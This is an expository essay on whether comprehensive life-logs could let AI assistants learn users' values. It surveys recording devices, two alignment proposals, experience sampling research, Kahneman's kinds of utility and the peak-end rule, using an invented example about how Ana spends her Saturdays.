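# Can comprehensive personal behavioral records ground value learning for AI assistants?

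## Life-logs, value learning and the kinds of utility

A life-log is a dense, mostly automatic record of a person's behavior and surroundings over months or years. It may include their messages, calendar, movements, purchases, photographs, heart rate, browsing history and, more recently, the text of their conversations. Most people who built life-logs wanted help remembering. Some researchers and writers are now considering whether an AI assistant could also use the log to learn what its owner cares about. This would be a form of value learning, which means inferring a person's values from evidence so that an AI system can act on them.

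A log holds several kinds of evidence about what its owner wants, and these can conflict. People choose things they do not enjoy, enjoy things they later dismiss as a waste of time, and look forward to things that disappoint them. An assistant that plans someone's weekend has to rank these kinds of evidence, even if its designers never think about the ranking.

### From Edgeworth to MyLifeBits

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined an instrument for recording pleasure. His "hedonimeter" would trace how much pleasure a person felt from moment to moment, as a curve on a moving surface. The area under the curve between two points in time would measure the person's happiness over that period. Edgeworth had no way to build the device, but some modern definitions of utility still add up pleasure over time in this way.

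The machines that engineers did build had a different aim. In 1945 the American engineer Vannevar Bush described the memex, a device that would store all of a person's books, records and communications and let them move from one item to the next by association. In *Save Everything*, Tan, Berry and colleagues (2007) present their work at Microsoft as a continuation of Bush's idea. Their system, MyLifeBits, was a database of records from the life of one man, the computer scientist Gordon Bell. It stored his scanned papers and email, the web pages he visited, his chat sessions and telephone calls, sound and video from his office and meetings, and all his mouse and keyboard activity. A companion device called SenseCam, a wide-angle camera worn on a neck cord, recorded life away from the desk. It took a photograph when its sensors detected a change in the light or the body heat of someone in front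 of it, or on a timer, for example every thirty seconds.

MyLifeBits recorded a great deal about what Bell did but very little about how he felt. Two of its features came somewhat closer to recording his evaluations. Tan and colleagues suggested that the log could be used to estimate how significant an item was from how often and how recently Bell had used it. They also described a screensaver that showed random photos and video clips and invited the user to comment on and rate them. Frequent use is behavioral evidence and may not agree with a rating, which is a judgment the user makes afterwards.

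Later research logs are shorter and denser. For *EgoLife* (2025), six people lived together for a week and wore AI glasses that filmed 300 hours of their shopping, cooking and conversation. *Can ChatGPT Learn My Life* (2025) examined what a system could learn from a week of one person's unlabeled first-person video.

### Recording devices in late 2026

Life-logging no longer requires a research laboratory. On October 15, Amazon (2026) announced two devices under the name of Bee, a start-up it had bought: Bee Frontier, worn on the wrist or clipped to clothes, and Bee Eclipse, which attaches magnetically to the back of a phone. Frontier went on sale that day, but Amazon gave no date for Eclipse (Rao, 2026, *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option*). When the owner switches it on, Bee turns conversations into summaries, to-do lists and reminders. The owner can also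 connect it to email, a calendar, photos and Apple's health data.

Besides taking notes, Bee picks out themes that recur in the owner's conversations and recommends personal goals and actions. If the owner links it to Amazon's shop, it can also recommend products based on things they mention. This is a rough form of value learning. In *Bee Here Now*, a review of a $75 Bee, Siegler (2026) reports that the device quickly worked out the names of the reviewer's family members and eventually their "wants and needs", although nobody had registered their voices. Siegler also says that Bee can make recordings. Amazon says that it deletes the audio after processing and never stores it.

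Apple's equivalent is not yet in general release. It consists of two listening features, Live Rewind and Siri Recap, for the company's newest watches, the Series 12 and the Ultra 4. The watches are on sale, but the features require watchOS 27.3, which was still in public testing on December 1, according to MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026). When the wearer double-clicks the crown, Live Rewind displays a transcript of the previous 15 seconds, then discards it after 30 seconds unless the wearer saves it.

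Siri Recap is closer to a life-log. According to Six Colors' *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* (2026), a small model on the watch first checks whether the wearer is taking part in the conversation. If so, the watch sends encrypted audio to the wearer's iPhone, which converts it to condensed text. Apple's servers then filter out sensitive personal information and return a summary. The summary does not attribute remarks to speakers, and the system deletes the text after seven days if the wearer does not use it.

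These are sensible precautions, but they also make the record less useful for learning anyone's values. "I should get out more" is evidence about the wearer only if the wearer said it. The filter also doesn't reliably keep other people out. Cox (2026) tested the beta over a long weekend for *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*. The watch summarized a barista's chats with other customers and a therapy session Cox's partner was having. An assistant learning from such a log would have to work out whom each entry was about before it could infer what that person valued.

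### Value learning and two proposals

For small tasks, people can simply tell an assistant what they want, but no list of instructions covers every case, and people often word their wishes badly. The essay *Guardian Angels* (2025), by the writer Gwern Branwen, quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that anyone who gives a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure it is the purpose they really desire. Value learning tries to avoid this problem by treating what the user does and says as clues to what they want. Someone who turns down every meeting before ten may dislike early starts, or may be taking a child to school. During the school holidays, the parent might accept an early meeting, while the person who dislikes early starts would probably still decline.

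One formal version of the task is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. An AI agent tries to maximize a person's reward function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the person values it. The agent does not know the function at the start and has to learn it from the person. In Gwern's account of the setting, the agent can always ask about a possible action before taking it. It can't do this with a passive log, and the two proposals that follow differ on this point.

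The first is *Lifelogging for Alignment & Immortality*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the user dev errata. Companies train language models to predict text from the web, but the post argues that a finished text leaves out most of what produced it, including the drafts, the writer's inner dialogue and the lifetime of experience behind both. Film of a person's whole day, shot from their own point of view, would leave out less. The post therefore proposes that 1,000 volunteers wear cameras for 14 hours a day over five years. Each would contribute 25,550 hours, for a total of about 2,900 years of footage.

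Collecting the data would cost about $1.4 million, a modest sum that excludes the cost of training a model on it. Cameras for 1,000 volunteers cost $300,000, at $300 each. At about three gigabytes per hour of video, each volunteer's recordings fill 77 terabytes. Storing them costs $770 per volunteer at the August 2024 price of $10 per terabyte, or $770,000 in total. Recruitment and management add $300,000.

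A model trained on this footage would predict a person's next action from all earlier footage of that person. Its author expects this to make the model safer, since a faithful imitation of a person would have values no worse than that person's. The post acknowledges that video does not capture inner thoughts, and that a model could match the behavior by a quite different mental process and then go wrong in unfamiliar situations. Its author thinks that risk is "not too great" because so much footage would leave few other ways to predict a person well, but the post offers no experiment to support this. The model would also learn behavior rather than values, so it would copy a person's bad habits as faithfully as their considered choices.

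*Guardian Angels*, which Gwern revised in June 2026, aims at the values more directly. It proposes a language model that emulates one user's personality, values and preferences, rather than the single all-purpose character that today's chatbots present to everyone. Training would begin with whatever the user has already written, such as emails, chat logs and past sessions. The model would then keep updating its weights as new material arrived, so that it retained corrections. Above all, it would ask the user questions, choosing those whose answers it could least predict. Gwern expects a burst of questions at first and a few hard ones a day later on. Life-logs have a supporting role and might help to start the model off or keep it current, though Gwern doubts that passive records reveal much about a person's deeper preferences.

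Gwern has been exploring a first prototype on about a gigabyte of personal text, and suggests that designers should plan for a system costing more than $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices. The essay proposes judging such a system only by its user's verdict, for example by how often the user endorses its output. The user seems the right judge, but may give different verdicts on Friday and Sunday, and the essay does not settle which one the model should learn from. Its stated principles lean toward the user's aspirations, because they include helping people "develop their ideals", and Gwern warns against settling for mediocrity.

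### Kinds of utility

Psychologists and economists already have names for most of these competing verdicts, and the standard ones come from *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997). The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Economists later used the word for the weight an outcome carries in a person's decisions, and largely dropped the old meaning. They had two reasons: nobody could measure pleasure, and nobody needed to, because rational people who want pleasure will choose whatever brings them most of it. If the second reason were sound, value learning from a life-log would be much simpler, because the assistant could read the choices and ignore the rest.

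Kahneman and colleagues reply with a story about a man with profound amnesia who has two toasters. The right one works normally, but the left one gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast, and he gasps and pulls back his hand. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so his choices show no preference between the toasters even though his experiences of them are very different. Few people have amnesia this severe, but the paper also reports similar gaps between choice and experience in people with normal memories. A life-log that listed only which toaster the man used each morning would not reveal the problem, but one with sound would include the gasp, and an assistant that recognized it as a sign of pain could get rid of the left toaster.

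Six terms cover the signals that matter here. The first five follow Kahneman and colleagues, with one change of name.

Momentary affect, which Kahneman and colleagues call instant utility, is how good or bad a moment feels while it lasts. Researchers can ask people to report it on the spot, estimate it from signs in the body, or use experience sampling, which prompts people through the day to report what they are doing and how they feel. The scale for momentary affect has a natural zero, where a moment feels neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

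Total utility is momentary affect added up over the whole duration of an episode. If u(t) stands for how the person feels at time t, and the episode runs from time 0 to time T, then

total utility = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt

Total utility is Edgeworth's area under the curve. It is a quantity an analyst calculates, rather than one anybody feels or reports, and the calculation assumes that every moment counts equally, whether early or late.

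Remembered utility is a person's overall evaluation of an episode after it has ended. It influences whether people later seek or avoid similar situations, while momentary affect guides what they do during the episode, as when pain makes someone take their weight off an injured foot. Kahneman and colleagues see no reason to expect that natural selection made remembered utility an accurate sum of momentary affect.

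Predicted utility is how a person expects a future episode to feel. A life-log may contain it in remarks, messages and plans.

Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and it is inferred from those choices. Logs contain more evidence of this kind than of any other, because every purchase, click and journey is a choice of some sort. The man with the toasters misleads an observer who relies on this evidence.

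The sixth term, reflective endorsement, is not part of their scheme. It means what a person approves of after considering the facts, the outcome and their own aims. Someone may endorse a painful afternoon with a dying friend and regret a pleasant one in a casino, and neither judgment reports how pleasant the afternoon was. Kahneman and colleagues allow for this. They apply their analysis only where a separate value judgment has already made experienced pleasure and pain a relevant standard, and they say that this does not cover all human outcomes.

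### Ana's Saturdays

An invented example shows the six signals together. Ana spends her free Saturdays either on a four-hour hill walk or watching four hours of video on the sofa. Hour by hour, the walk feels -2, 0, 0 and +5, because the climb is hard, the next two hours are neutral and the finish is splendid. The video feels +2, +2, +2 and +1. She picks the video on 8 Saturdays out of 10. On Fridays she predicts she would enjoy the walk more. Afterwards she says she wishes she walked more.

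| Signal | Ana's evidence | Favors |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary affect | Walk: -2, 0, 0, +5. Video: +2, +2, +2, +1 | Video for three hours, the walk in the fourth |
| Total utility | Walk: +3. Video: +7 | Video |
| Remembered utility | No rating of either afternoon | Open |
| Predicted utility | Expects on Fridays to enjoy the walk more | Walk |
| Decision utility | Picks video on 8 Saturdays of 10 | Video |
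| Reflective endorsement | Wishes afterwards that she walked more | Walk, if the wish survives reflection |

Nobody has asked Ana to rate each afternoon as a whole, so her remembered utility is unknown. One way to estimate it is the peak-end rule, which predicts such ratings from an episode's most intense moment and its end. Her wish to walk more is only a first sign of reflective endorsement, since it could be a settled view about how she wants to live or passing guilt.

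The two proposals would lead to different Saturdays for Ana, although both could be described as learning from her. A model that had learned to predict her next action would put on a video about eight Saturdays in ten. A guardian angel could ask her on Friday what she wanted to do the next day, and she would tell it to plan a walk.

### The argument in four premises

The case for grounding an assistant's value learning in a life-log needs four things to be true:

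1. The record captures enough evidence of the person's evaluations.
2. One of those evaluations, or some combination of them, deserves deference.
3. An AI system can recover that evaluation from the record.
4. The evaluation stays reliable once the assistant acts on it.

Deferring to a signal here means treating it as decisive when it conflicts with other signals about what the person wants. The premises are separate, and the case fails if any one of them is false.

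The first premise depends on whether Ana's devices record more than the choice of video. Her watch might record a fast pulse on the climb but not whether she hated it. Her remarks on Friday enter the log only if she says or writes them, and they help only if the log identifies them as hers.

The second premise depends on ethics as well as psychology, so better recordings will not settle it. Two people could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether Ana's assistant should book the walk.

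The third premise can fail even with a complete record and an agreed standard. Ana may pick the video because she likes it better, or because she is tired by Saturday and the sofa is closer than the hill. Both explanations fit the same ten Saturdays, but the help she needs depends on which one is true.

The fourth concerns how the assistant's actions affect later logs. Suppose the assistant decides that Ana prefers video and has one ready for her every Saturday morning. She watches more, so the following year's log contains stronger evidence that she prefers video, but the assistant produced some of that evidence.

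## Momentary affect and how it is measured

Ana's watch can record that she is climbing a hill, but the most direct way to find out how the climb feels is to ask her during it. Psychologists have a research method that asks people such questions many times a day. Participants carried beepers in the 1990s and now get the questions by phone. Software can also estimate feelings from sensor data, but researchers usually check those estimates against people's own reports, so both methods depend on the quality of those reports.

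### Experience sampling step by step

Experience sampling studies prompt people at random times, at fixed intervals, or after particular events. For random prompts, the software usually divides the waking day into blocks and picks an unpredictable moment in each, so that people can't prepare for the question and prompts can fall in any part of the day. Fixed-interval prompts, such as one every hour, suit routine behavior but can repeatedly catch people in the same situation. *Stress Detection Using Experience Sampling* gives the example of a study that questions people only at nine in the morning, which would reveal little beyond how they feel at work. Event-triggered prompts follow an occurrence such as a meal or an argument. They suit events that random prompts would rarely catch, although in many studies participants have to notice the event themselves and remember to report it.

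A wearable tracker can trigger survey prompts when it detects certain behavior. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, Bouchan, Cardon and colleagues (2026) gave Fitbit trackers to 626 adults in four European countries. Each person's phone sent seven random prompts a day, plus extra ones when the tracker had registered either 20 minutes without a step or five minutes of walking or running. The questions covered what people were doing, how they felt, where they were and who was with them. Answering took about two minutes, and people had 15 minutes to respond. The trackers sent their data about every 15 minutes, so a prompt could arrive up to 17 minutes after the end of the walk that triggered it.

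Many studies ask only one question about each feeling to reduce the burden on participants, as Siepe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding ecological momentary assessment data*. This makes it hard to tell a real change in feeling from a careless answer.

### Two studies by phone

In *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind*, Killingsworth and Gilbert (2010) used an iPhone app to contact people at random moments during their waking hours. They analyzed reports from 2,250 adults, about three-quarters of them in the United States. People rated how they felt on a slider from 0 (very bad) to 100 (very good), chose what they were doing from 22 activities, and said whether they were thinking about something other than that activity.

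Participants' minds were wandering in 46.9% of the reports, and their happiness ratings in those reports were 8.8 points lower on average. Unpleasant thoughts were associated with a drop of 23.9 points. What people were doing explained only 4.6% of the variation in a person's happiness from one report to the next, while mind wandering explained 10.8%. This is a problem for inferring feelings from an activity log. For example, Ana's log could show her on the sofa with a comedy playing while she worried about her father.

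MacKerron and Mourato (2013), in *Happiness is greater in natural environments*, used an app called Mappiness to collect 1,138,481 reports from 21,947 people in the UK over six months. By default, the app asked people twice a day how happy they felt, from "not at all" (0) to "extremely" (100), and recorded their location by GPS. After allowing for activity, company, weather and time of day, people were about 6 points happier on the coast than in a continuously built-up area. The analysis compared each person only with themselves, so this difference could not arise just because cheerful people live by the sea. It is less certain that being on the coast made people happier, since they may be more likely to go to the beach when they are already in a good mood.

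The circumstances in their model together explained 13.5% of the within-person variation in ratings. Some of the rest must be noise. The model also assumed that each circumstance affected everyone equally, so a model fitted to one person might explain more. Still, a good life-log contains these kinds of facts, and they left most of the variation unexplained.

*Are You Happy While You Work?* (Bryson and MacKerron, 2013) analyzed 1.6 million Mappiness reports and ranked 40 activities by how happy people were while doing them. Paid work came second from last, above being sick in bed. An assistant that simply tried to remove its user's worst-rated hours would therefore start with the hours spent at work. Yet people who lose their jobs become much less satisfied with their lives, and the paper cites evidence that they do not recover until they leave unemployment.

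### Why rare activities have the worst estimates

Suppose a woman answers five prompts a day for 30 days, rating her feelings from -5 to +5, and that her ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. If the reports are independent of one another, the standard error of an average, which measures its likely distance from the true value, is

standard error = standard deviation / √(number of reports)

For all 150 reports, the standard error is 1.5/√150, or about 0.12, so the woman's true average for the month probably lies within about 0.24 of the measured one. If only six of the reports came while she was visiting her elderly mother, the standard error for the visits is 1.5/√6, or about 0.61, and the plausible range is about 1.2 points in each direction. To measure the visits as precisely as the month, she would need 150 reports from visits alone. Since visits supply 4% of her reports, she would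 have to answer 3,750 in total, which would take more than two years.

Even in very large samples, estimates are less precise for activities that people rarely report. In the Mappiness data, MacKerron and Mourato could estimate the effect of walking on happiness with a standard error of 0.18 points, because 13,847 reports mentioned it. For hunting and fishing, which appeared in 293 reports, the standard error was 1.36 points.

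Ana's walk is harder to measure than the visits because its hourly values vary so much. The four values of -2, 0, 0 and +5 have a standard deviation of about 2.6, so six random reports would give a standard error of about 1.1. That is larger than the walk's true average of 0.75 an hour, so six reports could not establish whether she enjoys it.

Real reports are not independent, which makes the estimates even less precise. Two ratings from the same walk are both affected by the same weather, the same company and whatever Ana was worrying about that morning. If six reports came in pairs from three visits, with a correlation of 0.5 within each pair, the standard error for the mother's visits would rise from 0.61 to 0.75.

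An assistant could send extra prompts whenever it recognized a rare activity, but it would have to know beforehand which activities mattered. Mixing these event-based prompts with timed ones also has risks. Cobb and Gross's *Assessing Users' Momentary Experience with the Experience Sampling Method* describes one study in which the two kinds gave equivalent data on social interactions. In another study it describes, people reported more pleasant and more intense feelings when prompted by events than when prompted by a timer.

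### Missed prompts and reactions to the questions

People leave many prompts unanswered. Bouchan and colleagues cite an average response rate of 79% across 477 articles, but their own participants answered 63.4% of prompts, and Mappiness users gave valid responses to 48%. Dutch adolescents and young adults in *Young people's compliance with the Experience Sampling Method (ESM)* answered 33.8% over three weeks. The largest group among them, 498 of 1,139, started with a low response rate that then fell further. Low response rates would be a problem for a life-log assistant, which would need people's cooperation for years.

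Random gaps only reduce precision. Gaps that depend on mood distort the average. Imagine that Ana feels +2 half the time and -2 the other half, and that she answers 80% of prompts in good moments but 40% in bad ones. Her response rate is a respectable 60%. Her true average is 0, but the average of her answers is

(0.8 × 2 + 0.4 × (-2)) / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 0.67

Asking her ten times as often would leave this error exactly where it is.

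It is hard to measure how large the error is because researchers don't know how people felt when they didn't answer. Some Mappiness users reported that, after a while, they tended to respond when they were feeling good. MacKerron and Mourato repeated their analysis with only each person's first ten reports and found similar results, which suggests that this habit did not create the link with nature. In *Momentary Mood and Affiliation Following Social Interactions in the Digital Age*, people with more symptoms of anxiety or depression answered about as often as others. That is reassuring for comparisons between people, but any one of them might still skip prompts that arrived in bad moments. In the four-country study, the odds of an answer were 23% lower at weekends than on weekdays, a pattern that would leave less evidence about how Ana should spend her Saturdays.

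Asking people how they feel can also change what is being measured, an effect psychologists call measurement reactivity. According to *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, people's feelings or behavior may change, or they may start to use the scale differently.

The evidence is mixed. Participants in *Do Weight Suppression and Body Mass Index Predict Daily Body Image* reported more dissatisfaction with their bodies as the prompts continued, but weaker urges to diet, exercise excessively or eat unhealthily. The review *Daily life after the death of a loved one* describes a study in which bereaved people reported less severe grief after a period of sampling than before it, though grief may also ease by itself. By contrast, *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Fatigue in Adults with Cerebral Palsy* found no systematic shift in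 tiredness across the days of the study. Kahneman and colleagues cite several experiments in which rating an episode as it happened had little or no effect on how people judged it afterwards.

Researchers can check self-reports of physical activity against a device. *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior* compared participants' reports of their own movement with readings from accelerometers they wore at the time. The gap between the two changed over time under one schedule of questions but showed no detectable change under another, which asked about something close to the present moment. This favors short questions about the present. However, no comparable device measures pleasure. If Ana's ratings fall over a year, her assistant will struggle to tell whether her Saturdays have become less enjoyable or she has become bored with the rating slider.

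### The Day Reconstruction Method

A cheaper method, the Day Reconstruction Method, asks people about the previous day. Daniel Kahneman, Alan Krueger and three co-authors introduced it in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004). Participants first divide the day into episodes and give each a short name, such as "commuting to work", in a diary that nobody else will read. *As cold as a fish?* explains that this stage is meant to bring back the whole day before any questions about feelings, so that the most memorable events do not crowd out the rest. Participants then record when each episode began and ended, what they were doing and with whom, and rate how they felt. The scale listed by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health has 12 feelings, four positive and eight negative, each rated from 0 to 6.

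The 2004 study applied the method to 909 employed women and, according to the news release *New method measures emotional quality of daily experience* (2004), compared 28 types of activity. Work had the second-lowest score for positive feelings, just above commuting, and the highest for negative ones. Bryson and MacKerron note in their summary that the women rated time with the boss especially poorly and time with other colleagues much better. The results closely matched established findings from experience sampling.

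Day reconstruction and timed prompts can agree on such general patterns but still disagree about one person's day. Several studies reviewed by Cobb and Gross found that the two methods gave similar averages, but another found that day reconstruction missed detailed changes in mood and fatigue. A further study in the review, by Lucas and colleagues, concluded that for many common purposes researchers cannot assume the two methods provide the same information. Cobb and Gross also compared the methods in 17 people and found that the average length of an episode differed between them. The sample is tiny, but the result matters here because total utility depends on how long each feeling lasted.

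A life-log could help with this weakness. It already contains the times, places and often the companions, so the user would only have to supply the feelings. A log could also make it easier to reconstruct many days, which is important because one day is not enough. Hudson, Anusic and colleagues (2020) found in *Comparing the Reliability and Validity of Global Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* that people's ratings of their lives as a whole were more stable than measures from day reconstruction, as one would expect if days differ.

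### From moments to total utility

Even with perfect ratings of every moment, someone has to combine the ratings to decide which of two afternoons was better. They could add the ratings, average them, or judge each afternoon by its best moment.

Kahneman and colleagues use three axioms to justify adding up momentary affect over an episode. The axioms apply to a utility profile, which gives the level of momentary affect at every point in the episode.

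1. Joining a neutral period to a profile leaves its total utility unchanged.
2. Raising momentary affect at any point never lowers the profile's total utility.
3. Replacing one part of a profile with a part that has higher total utility raises the total utility of the whole.

Averaging breaks the first axiom, because adding a neutral hour to the end of a pleasant afternoon lowers the average. Judging by the best moment breaks the third, because improving a mediocre hour would not raise the value of the whole afternoon.

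The theorem states that, given some technical conditions, the three axioms hold if and only if total utility ranks profiles by

∫₀ᵀ v(u(t)) dt

This is the earlier formula for total utility, in which u(t) is momentary affect, with an added function v that converts each level of affect into a value. The function never decreases as affect rises, and it gives a neutral moment the value 0.

The proof starts by cutting the episode into equal slices. The third axiom implies that the ranking of two ways to fill some slices does not depend on what fills the others. An earlier theorem about such rankings then lets us write total utility as a sum with one term per slice. The first axiom implies that a good hour followed by a neutral hour is worth the same as those hours in reverse order, so every slice must use the same v. The second axiom ensures that v never decreases. As the slices get thinner,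 the sum becomes an integral.

The order of experiences therefore does not affect total utility, which depends only on how much time a person spends at each level of affect. Ana's walk would have the same total if the splendid hour came first and the hard climb last.

If v leaves the ratings as they are, the totals are still 3 for the walk and 7 for the video, so the video ranks higher. But the three axioms allow many other choices of v. Suppose intense feelings count for more, so that v squares each rating and keeps its sign. The walk then scores -4 + 0 + 0 + 25 = 21 and the video 4 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 13, so the Saturday with the walk ranks higher, although Ana's feelings have not changed.

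Kahneman and colleagues can rule out the squares with a further axiom: if two profiles both rise by the same amount for the same length of time, their ranking stays the same. This makes a step from 0 to 1 worth as much as a step from 4 to 5, which may not be true of Ana's slider. Without this axiom, somebody has to judge how much extra duration makes up for lower intensity, and collecting more ratings does not settle that. For example, if one minute at -5 is as bad as two minutes at -3, then v(-5) must be twice v(-3).

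Totals also depend on where zero is set. The Mappiness slider runs from "not at all" happy to "extremely" happy and does not mark a neutral point. If an analyst sets zero one point too low, the error adds 4 points to the total for a four-hour walk but 1 point to the total for a one-hour swim. Ana's two afternoons are equally long, so this error would not change her result.

### Football, beer and future Tuesdays

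The claim that order does not matter looks wrong at first. *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (Mitrouchev, 2023) gives the example of John, who likes football and beer. If he plays first, he rates the game 6 and the beer 7, because he has earned it. If he drinks first, he rates the beer 5 and the game -3, because he is running on a full stomach. The totals are 13 and 2.

Kahneman and colleagues had already answered objections of this kind. They agree that the appeal of an afternoon walk depends on whether someone spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. But their axioms are about feelings rather than events, and the ratings already include any effect of the order of events. John's two evenings have different ratings, 6 and 7 in one and 5 and -3 in the other, so they are not the same moments rearranged.

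This reply preserves the theorem but makes it less useful for planning. An assistant can move a beer to another evening, but the person might not rate it 7 then. Mitrouchev suggests that the theory may need a condition on the time between episodes. If the football and the beer were a week apart, neither would affect the other much, and their order could safely be ignored.

Mitrouchev also questions time neutrality, the principle that a moment counts equally whenever it occurs. One example is a man who rates his feelings at -2 when he gets up for work and 7 when he plays with his cat in the evening, and who gives the evening more weight. This example isn't very convincing, because the higher rating already reflects the greater pleasure, and extra weight would count it twice. A better test is someone who weights two equal feelings differently only because of when they occur. The philosopher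 Derek Parfit imagined a person who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays and would therefore choose agony on a Tuesday over much milder pain on the Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational because a date is no reason to prefer more pain, but Mitrouchev wonders whether people always need a reason.

Kahneman and colleagues defend neutrality on more practical grounds, arguing that giving less weight to later moments favors actions with immediate benefits and long-term harms, including many self-destructive habits. They also argue that total utility is not an evaluation from any particular point in time, so it has no present from which to discount later moments.

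### The shape of a life

The philosopher David Velleman raises a more serious objection in *Well-Being and Time* (1991). He compares two lives with equal amounts of good and bad, one that begins in hardship and steadily improves and another that begins happily and declines. The corollary ranks them equally if their moments feel the same, yet many people would say the improving life was better.

Velleman's explanation is that later events can change the significance of earlier ones. Suppose a couple has ten years of trouble. In one version they divorce, and one of them finds happiness with someone else. In another they learn from the trouble and become happy together. Both versions may have felt equally bad during the trouble and equally good afterward. But the bad years were largely a waste in the first version, while in the second they contributed to the couple's later happiness.

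The answer to the example of John's beer does not work here, because it relied on differences in how the moments felt, and this example assumes there are none. Defenders of total utility must either deny that the second life went better or accept that something besides momentary affect matters.

Kahneman and colleagues can accept this, because they limit their theory to cases where a separate value judgment has already made experience a relevant criterion. Velleman's couple would fall outside that scope. *Back to Kahneman* (Read, 2024) makes a similar point using the popular image of Vincent van Gogh, who struggled all his life without reward. Van Gogh might have preferred that life to a happier, unremarkable one, and a perfect record of his pleasures and pains would not show that he was wrong to prefer it.

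Read then proposes two conditions that the separate value judgment would have to establish. The first is comprehensiveness, which means the measure must capture everything relevant that the person feels at the time. Kahneman's studies included patients who rated their pain during a colonoscopy. They may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity, and it is not clear that a pain scale registered these.

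The second condition, personal independence, requires an episode to add the same amount to any life without changing the rest of it. Read cannot think of an episode that meets it. Even a colonoscopy fails, since Read had a painful one as a PhD student and still doubles up in fear at the memory. Measuring over a longer period captures more after-effects, but some may always fall outside any period shorter than a whole life. Read concludes that the theory may apply to very few cases, or none.

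Ana's totals cover only the four hours of each activity, so they leave out any later effects on her mood. If the walk left her one point happier for the next five hours, and the video had no such effect, the walk's total would rise from 3 to 8 and overtake the video's 7. Read's standard may still be stricter than an assistant needs, because choosing between two Saturdays requires only a ranking. To reverse this one, the after-effects would have to differ by more than four points in the walk's favor. A few more prompts on Saturday evenings would help to show whether they do.

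## Remembered utility and the peak-end rule

Few people will answer prompts every Saturday evening for years, but people regularly judge past experiences in star ratings, restaurant reviews, diary entries and messages telling a friend how the weekend went. These judgments express remembered utility. To learn from them, an assistant needs to know how they relate to what the person felt at the time.

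Daniel Kahneman and several co-authors studied this relationship in the 1990s. Their best-known finding, the peak-end rule, is that remembered utility is close to the average of an episode's most intense moment and its end:

remembered utility ≈ (peak + end) / 2

The peak is the moment furthest from neutral, whether good or bad. The formula does not include the episode's length. A related finding, called duration neglect, is that length has little or no effect of its own on how people evaluate an episode afterwards.

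For Ana, the rule reverses the ranking of her two afternoons:

| Afternoon | Feeling in each hour | Total | Average | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | +2, +2, +2, +1 | 7 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| Walk | -2, 0, 0, +5 | 3 | 0.75 | 5 |
| Walk, then an hour in a café | -2, 0, 0, +5, +1 | 4 | 0.8 | 3 |

In the last row, the mildly pleasant hour at the café raises total utility from 3 to 4 but lowers the peak-end score from 5 to 3, because the afternoon now ends at +1 instead of +5. If Ana's memory follows the peak-end rule, she will look back less fondly on this afternoon than on the walk alone, even though it included everything she enjoyed about the walk and an extra hour she enjoyed. Under the axioms described earlier, adding a pleasant hour can't lower total utility.

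### Films, colonoscopies and cold water

Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people 16 short films without plots, half of them pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had a version of about 45 seconds and one of about two minutes with much the same content, and each person saw a mixture of short and long versions. The viewers turned a knob to show how they felt from moment to moment, then rated each film as a whole. Kahneman and colleagues report that the peak-end average correlated .77 with the later ratings of pleasant films and .69 with those of unpleasant ones. With peak and end controlled for, the correlations between length and rating were .06 and -.02.

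Perhaps viewers took "overall" to mean "at its strongest". In a second study, researchers therefore asked people to help choose unpleasant clips for a videotape that would cause future viewers as little unpleasantness as possible. That wording should have favored the short versions, but length had no effect on the rankings.

The next study took place at a Toronto hospital, where patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy. The procedure took 23 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 13. The peak-end average correlated .67 with patients' later ratings of the total pain, while the length of the procedure correlated only .03. For 53 patients who gave no reports during the procedure, an observer estimated their discomfort instead. The peak-end average of those estimates predicted the patients' own ratings about equally well (.71), which suggests that the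 result didn't depend on minute-by-minute reporting drawing patients' attention to the worst and last moments.

Correlations like these do not show that a better ending causes a better memory. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (*Memories of colonoscopy*, 2003) tested for a causal effect in a randomized trial of 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but usually less painful than what came before. These procedures lasted about a minute longer on average. These patients reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and remembered less discomfort overall (4.4 against 4.9 on a 10-centimeter scale).

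The effect is real but modest. Over about the next five years, 53% of the patients who had the longer procedure returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. This difference was statistically significant only after adjustment for medical history, the reason for the procedure and its findings. The trial also provides some evidence against a strict reading of the rule, because average pain correlated more strongly with remembered discomfort (.56) than either peak pain (.44) or pain in the final minutes (.33) did alone.

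The cold-water experiment is the most striking of the group because people acted on their memories. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to do two trials, one with each hand. In the short trial, they held the hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. The long trial added 30 seconds in which the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still painful. Half the students did the long trial first. All then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 (69%) chose the long one.

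The rule also predicts which students would choose the long trial. For 21 students, the pain eased noticeably in its last 30 seconds, from an average of about 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale that ran to 14. If 8.5 was their peak, the short trial has a peak-end score of 8.5 and the long one about 6.5. Seventeen of these 21 chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief, so their two trials had similar scores. Five of them chose the long trial and six chose the short one.

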